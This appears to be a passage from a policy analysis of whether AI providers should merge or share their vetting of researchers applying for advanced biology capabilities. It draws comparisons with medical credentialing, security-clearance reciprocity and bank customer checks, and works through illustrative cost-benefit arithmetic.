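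Neither of them was harmed by duplicated vetting. Merging four companies' checks would not help a scientist who isn't eligible for any of them, unless the merged check accepted individuals. Duplication adds only the work, waiting and wrongful refusals that come with the second and later checks. AI providers do not appear to have published figures for this burden. It may grow as programmes open up: Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* now invites life-science researchers to apply for advanced capabilities, which gives scientists already approved by OpenAI a reason to go through vetting again.

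### What repeated applications cost doctors

American doctors have faced this kind of repetition for decades. Before a health insurer adds a doctor to its network, it checks the doctor's licence, training and record, a process called credentialing. CAQH's *Credentialing* reports a 2019 survey of 1,240 medical practices with an average of about 20 health plan contracts each. Practices that sent in their details in several ways spent $2,068 a month on credentialing, while those that used one platform spent $1,250, or 40% less. CAQH, a non-profit alliance founded by insurers, estimated that moving every practice to one platform could save $2.26 billion a year.

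CAQH runs such a platform, so it has an interest in reporting a large figure. Practices with more contracts are also more likely to need several methods, as CAQH points out, so part of the difference may come from dealing with more insurers. Even if the figure is taken at face value, 60% of the cost remained with a single platform, because somebody still had to collect the documents, keep them current and answer questions.

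A shared form may also do little to shorten the wait for a decision. *Physicians embrace 1-stop credentialing system* (Adams, 2006) describes the early years of CAQH's shared application form for doctors, some of whom had been filling in as many as 17 applications. CAQH estimated that the form saved doctors and their staff 1.1 million hours a year, worth $33 million. Yet one insurer in Albany, New York, reported that the time to receive and review an application had fallen only from 60 days to 55. The insurer still had to make its own decision. A scientist with a grant deadline might care more about the wait than about the time saved on paperwork.

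Repetition can introduce errors too. The American Hospital Association's *Survey* (2019) describes the related burden of keeping insurers' directories of doctors up to date, which CAQH estimated costs practices $2.76 billion a year. A CAQH executive suggested that the fragmented system "may be undermining the accuracy of the data". A practice that has to update 20 directories on different schedules will sometimes forget one. Similarly, a laboratory might tell one AI provider that its safety officer had left but forget to tell the other three, whose approvals would then rest on an outdated record.

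Shared forms for healthcare credentialing have existed for two decades, but *Opportunities for CMS to improve healthcare access and equity* reports that credentialing still varies between states, insurers and plans, and that the paperwork reduces the availability of care. AI providers have only a few programmes so far, so they could agree on a common form before each builds its own system around a different one.

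### Accepted clearances and abandoned bank schemes

US government agencies have tried to save more by accepting one another's decisions. A 2004 law requires them to accept security clearances that other agencies have granted, with exceptions such as new information that counts against the person. An agency that won't accept a clearance may have to pay for a new investigation. In 2012 the government charged agencies about $4,000 for a new investigation at the top-secret level and $260 at the secret level. The employee may also wait months to start classified work. The GAO found in 2010 that agencies did not fully track how often they accepted each other's clearances, so the total cost of refusing them can't be calculated.

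Accepting a clearance also means accepting any mistake in it. In 2013 Aaron Alexis, an employee of a defence contractor, killed 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard. He had held a secret clearance since 2008, when he was in the navy, and the contractor relied on it years later. The background report behind the clearance mentioned an arrest in Seattle but left out that he had shot out a car's tyres. The contractor said it had also bought two commercial background checks, which found nothing worse than a minor traffic offence. A full new investigation might have uncovered the shooting and his later misconduct, but paying for another search does not guarantee new information, as the commercial checks show.

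Banks also duplicate checks on their customers. A company that opens accounts at six banks has to prove six times who owns it and where its money comes from. Several groups of banks have therefore planned shared services, often called utilities, to collect and check this information once. Singapore's banks and their regulator abandoned one in 2018 because it would have cost more than it was expected to save. Five Dutch banks built a joint service to look for money laundering across their combined transactions. They began to wind it down in 2024, after new European rules restricted that kind of sharing.

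Legal responsibility is another obstacle. Under international standards, a bank that relies on somebody else's check of a customer remains responsible if the check was wrong, so a cautious bank has reason to repeat it. A more modest scheme, a registry run by the payments network SWIFT, has lasted since 2014. Banks post their own documents there for other banks to read, and each reader still makes its own decision. AI providers could probably start more easily with a registry like this than with a central body, because they could share documents without first agreeing on whom to approve or who is to blame for a mistake.

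### What 150,000 hours could buy

Suppose 10,000 researchers each apply to four providers, and each check takes five hours of staff and applicant time combined. The four checks take

10,000 × 4 × 5 = 200,000 hours

while one check for each researcher would take 50,000. The extra 150,000 hours are roughly a year's work for 90 people. Ten thousand is a plausible number of researchers: Anthropic opened that many subscription places for scientists in August 2026, although those subscriptions do not loosen the restrictions on biology.

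The true figure could be much lower. If researchers applied to 1.5 providers on average, duplicate checks would take 25,000 hours. The figure would also fall if companies vetted organisations instead of individuals, as OpenAI does. If the 10,000 researchers were spread over 500 organisations and each check took 20 hours, four providers would need 40,000 hours and one central body would need 10,000. The doctors' experience also suggests that merging the checks would save less time than the simple multiplication implies.

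Spread evenly, 150,000 hours would give each researcher a 20-hour check instead of a five-hour one. Concentrating the time on the riskiest access would make more sense. If 1,000 researchers wanted help with dangerous viruses, reviewers could spend 150 hours on each, enough to visit the laboratory and interview colleagues.

A different kind of check, such as a telephone call to each applicant's department, could take even less time. If each call took an hour, including the time spent trying to reach someone, checking all 10,000 researchers would take 10,000 hours. That would leave plenty of time for monitoring and appeals. A central body would need an appeals process because the people it refused could not apply elsewhere. If it wrongly refused 1,000 researchers and spent 20 hours on each appeal, the appeals would take 20,000 hours.

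But nobody controls all 150,000 hours. Some belong to applicants, who would presumably spend the time they saved on research, and the rest are spread across four companies' budgets. Merging the checks would allow a deeper one only if the companies agreed to give the central body the resources they saved. They might keep them instead, in which case the central body would do only one five-hour check.

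### When another check is worth its cost

Another check breaks even when the harm it can be expected to prevent equals what it costs in review, delay and wrongful refusals. It is worth adding if

D × Δp × H > R + L + W

D is the number of dangerous applicants, and Δp is how much the check lowers each one's chance of getting the access they need. H is the average harm done by a dangerous applicant who gets access, including the many who would try to cause harm and fail. The check's downsides are R, the cost of reviewing, L, the loss from delay, and W, the loss from refusing additional honest people.

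Suppose a central body is considering a second check that every applicant would also have to pass. There are 10,000 honest applicants and ten dangerous ones. As in the earlier examples, each check wrongly approves 5% of dangerous applicants and wrongly refuses 10% of honest ones, and the wrongful refusals are independent. An hour of work costs $100, and a year's access is worth $50,000 in useful research.

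| Cost of the second check | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Review | 50,000 hours | $5 million |
| Delay | Two more weeks for the 8,100 honest applicants who pass both checks | $16 million |
| Wrongful refusal | 900 more honest applicants lose a year's access | $45 million |

The total is about $66 million, and reviewing accounts for less than a tenth of it, so complaints about duplicated paperwork may concern the smallest of the three costs. If a year's access were worth only $5,000, the total would be about $11 million and reviewing would make up nearly half.

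The second check prevents less harm if it repeats the first one's mistakes. If the two checks' errors were independent, the second would reduce the expected number of dangerous people admitted from 0.5 to 0.025, and it would be worth the money if H was above about $140 million. With the uneven difficulty described earlier, H would have to be above about $200 million. H would be $200 million if one in 1,000 of the dangerous people admitted caused a $200 billion disaster. If both checkers accept the same forged letters every time, Δp is zero and the second check isn't worth paying for at any value of H.

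Where one approval is enough, separate checks fail this test even before the cost of the additional hours is included. Four providers with independent errors would let 18.5% of dangerous applicants in somewhere, compared with 5% for a central body, so the additional reviewing increases the expected harm. Any benefit has to come from giving more honest applicants access. In this example, a central body would wrongly refuse 1,000 of the 10,000 honest applicants, while only one would be refused by all four separate providers. That additional access is worth about $50 million, or $35 million after paying for the additional 150,000 hours. But about 1.35 more dangerous people would also get in somewhere, so separate checks would be better overall only if H was below about $26 million.

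H and the other figures are invented, and reasonable people could disagree about H by a factor of a thousand. The calculation is most useful for showing which disagreements matter. Someone who thinks a misused model could plausibly cause a pandemic will find separate approvals hard to defend, no matter how little time the forms take. The 1,000 refusals are, with good reason, a bigger worry for people who think a model would add little to what a trained virologist can already do.

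### Sharing the documents and keeping the decisions

Hospitals divide the work differently, into credentialing and privileging. CMS (2011), the federal agency that runs the Medicare insurance programme, describes credentialing as establishing whether a doctor's qualifications are genuine and appropriate. Privileging also considers the doctor's training, experience and clinical skill, and determines what the doctor may do at a particular hospital. One organisation can confirm a medical degree for many hospitals, but a hospital without a heart unit has no reason to authorise even an excellent surgeon to perform heart surgery there.

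For years the rules allowed less sharing. According to National Law Review, hospitals in Medicare had to consider each practitioner individually, even one who treated patients by video and was already approved at another hospital. CMS (2011) called this an "undue hardship and financial burden" and let hospitals use a simpler process for such practitioners. PracticeLink reports that CMS estimated the change would save about $1,500 per doctor. Another reason for the change, according to the law firm Hall Render (2011), is that small hospitals may lack the expertise to judge a distant specialist, so their separate checks could be weak as well as expensive. A small AI company with no virologist would have much the same problem reviewing a virology project.

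The new rule lets a small hospital adopt another hospital's judgement as well as its document checks. In return, the small hospital has to report complaints and harm to patients to the other hospital. Without these reports, a hospital that misjudged a doctor might keep recommending that doctor to others.

Insurers can now buy a version of this arrangement. Medallion's *CredAlliance* offers them shared verification of doctors' records "without sacrificing credentialing independence", where "independence" means only that each insurer makes its own decision. Medallion claims in its marketing that insurers typically cut their credentialing costs by 75%.

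AI providers could share the checks of identity, employment and qualifications, while each provider reviewed the project, chose the level of access and monitored use. If checking documents took three of the five hours in the earlier example and reviewing the project took two, the shared check would take 30,000 hours and the four project reviews 80,000. The total would be 110,000 hours instead of 200,000, and the providers could use some of the 90,000 hours saved for telephone calls.

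The table shows how this affects risk. It assumes that false documents get past each provider's document check 10% of the time and that the project review then approves half of those applicants, which gives the 5% error rate. It also assumes that a dangerous applicant applies to all four providers and that checks run separately by each provider err independently.

| Arrangement | At least one approves | All four approve |
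|---|---|---|
| Four document checks, four project reviews | 18.5% | 0.000625% |
| One shared document check, four project reviews | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| The same, with a shared check that misses half as many | 4.7% | 0.3% |

Sharing the document check halves the chance that Keller gets in somewhere, because he has one chance to pass off his letter instead of four. However many providers join, his chance of admission can't exceed the 10% chance that his letter passes the shared check, whereas with fully separate checks it rises with every new provider. Improving the shared check lowers that 10% limit for everyone, including the customers of the laxest company.

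The drawback of a shared check is common-cause failure. If the check accepts the letter, all four project reviewers start out believing that Keller runs a vaccine laboratory. Sharing the check makes his chance of approval by all four 1,000 times as high as with separate checks. The project reviews may not be independent either, since the reviewers read the same project description. If they always agreed, he would gain access at all four providers 5% of the time, the same rate as with a central body.

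A shared document check would help least against real scientists, like those in Anthropic's five cases. It might have exposed that they worked in regions Anthropic does not serve, and a provider could have refused them for that reason. But a scientist with a real job in a permitted country and an undisclosed purpose would always pass the document check. With the project reviews in the table, at least one of the four providers would approve that scientist 94% of the time, whether or not the providers shared the document check. Only better project review and monitoring could lower that figure.

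A shared check could also shut honest people out of every provider at once. The risk would be smaller if the result listed which facts had been confirmed and which had not, instead of giving a single yes or no. A provider could then make its own inquiries about a virologist whose small institute had not answered the telephone. It would have to investigate the missing fact, because ignoring the gap would give Keller four chances again.

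The immunology student on OpenAI's forum proposed something close to a personal version of this: a yearly check of a researcher's background, publications and evidence of work in the field, along with a questionnaire. If every provider accepted the result, the student and the virologist in Taiwan could prove who they were without an institutional account. But no institution would have promised to supervise them and report misuse, so a provider might give them narrower access than it would give a university laboratory and monitor their use more closely.
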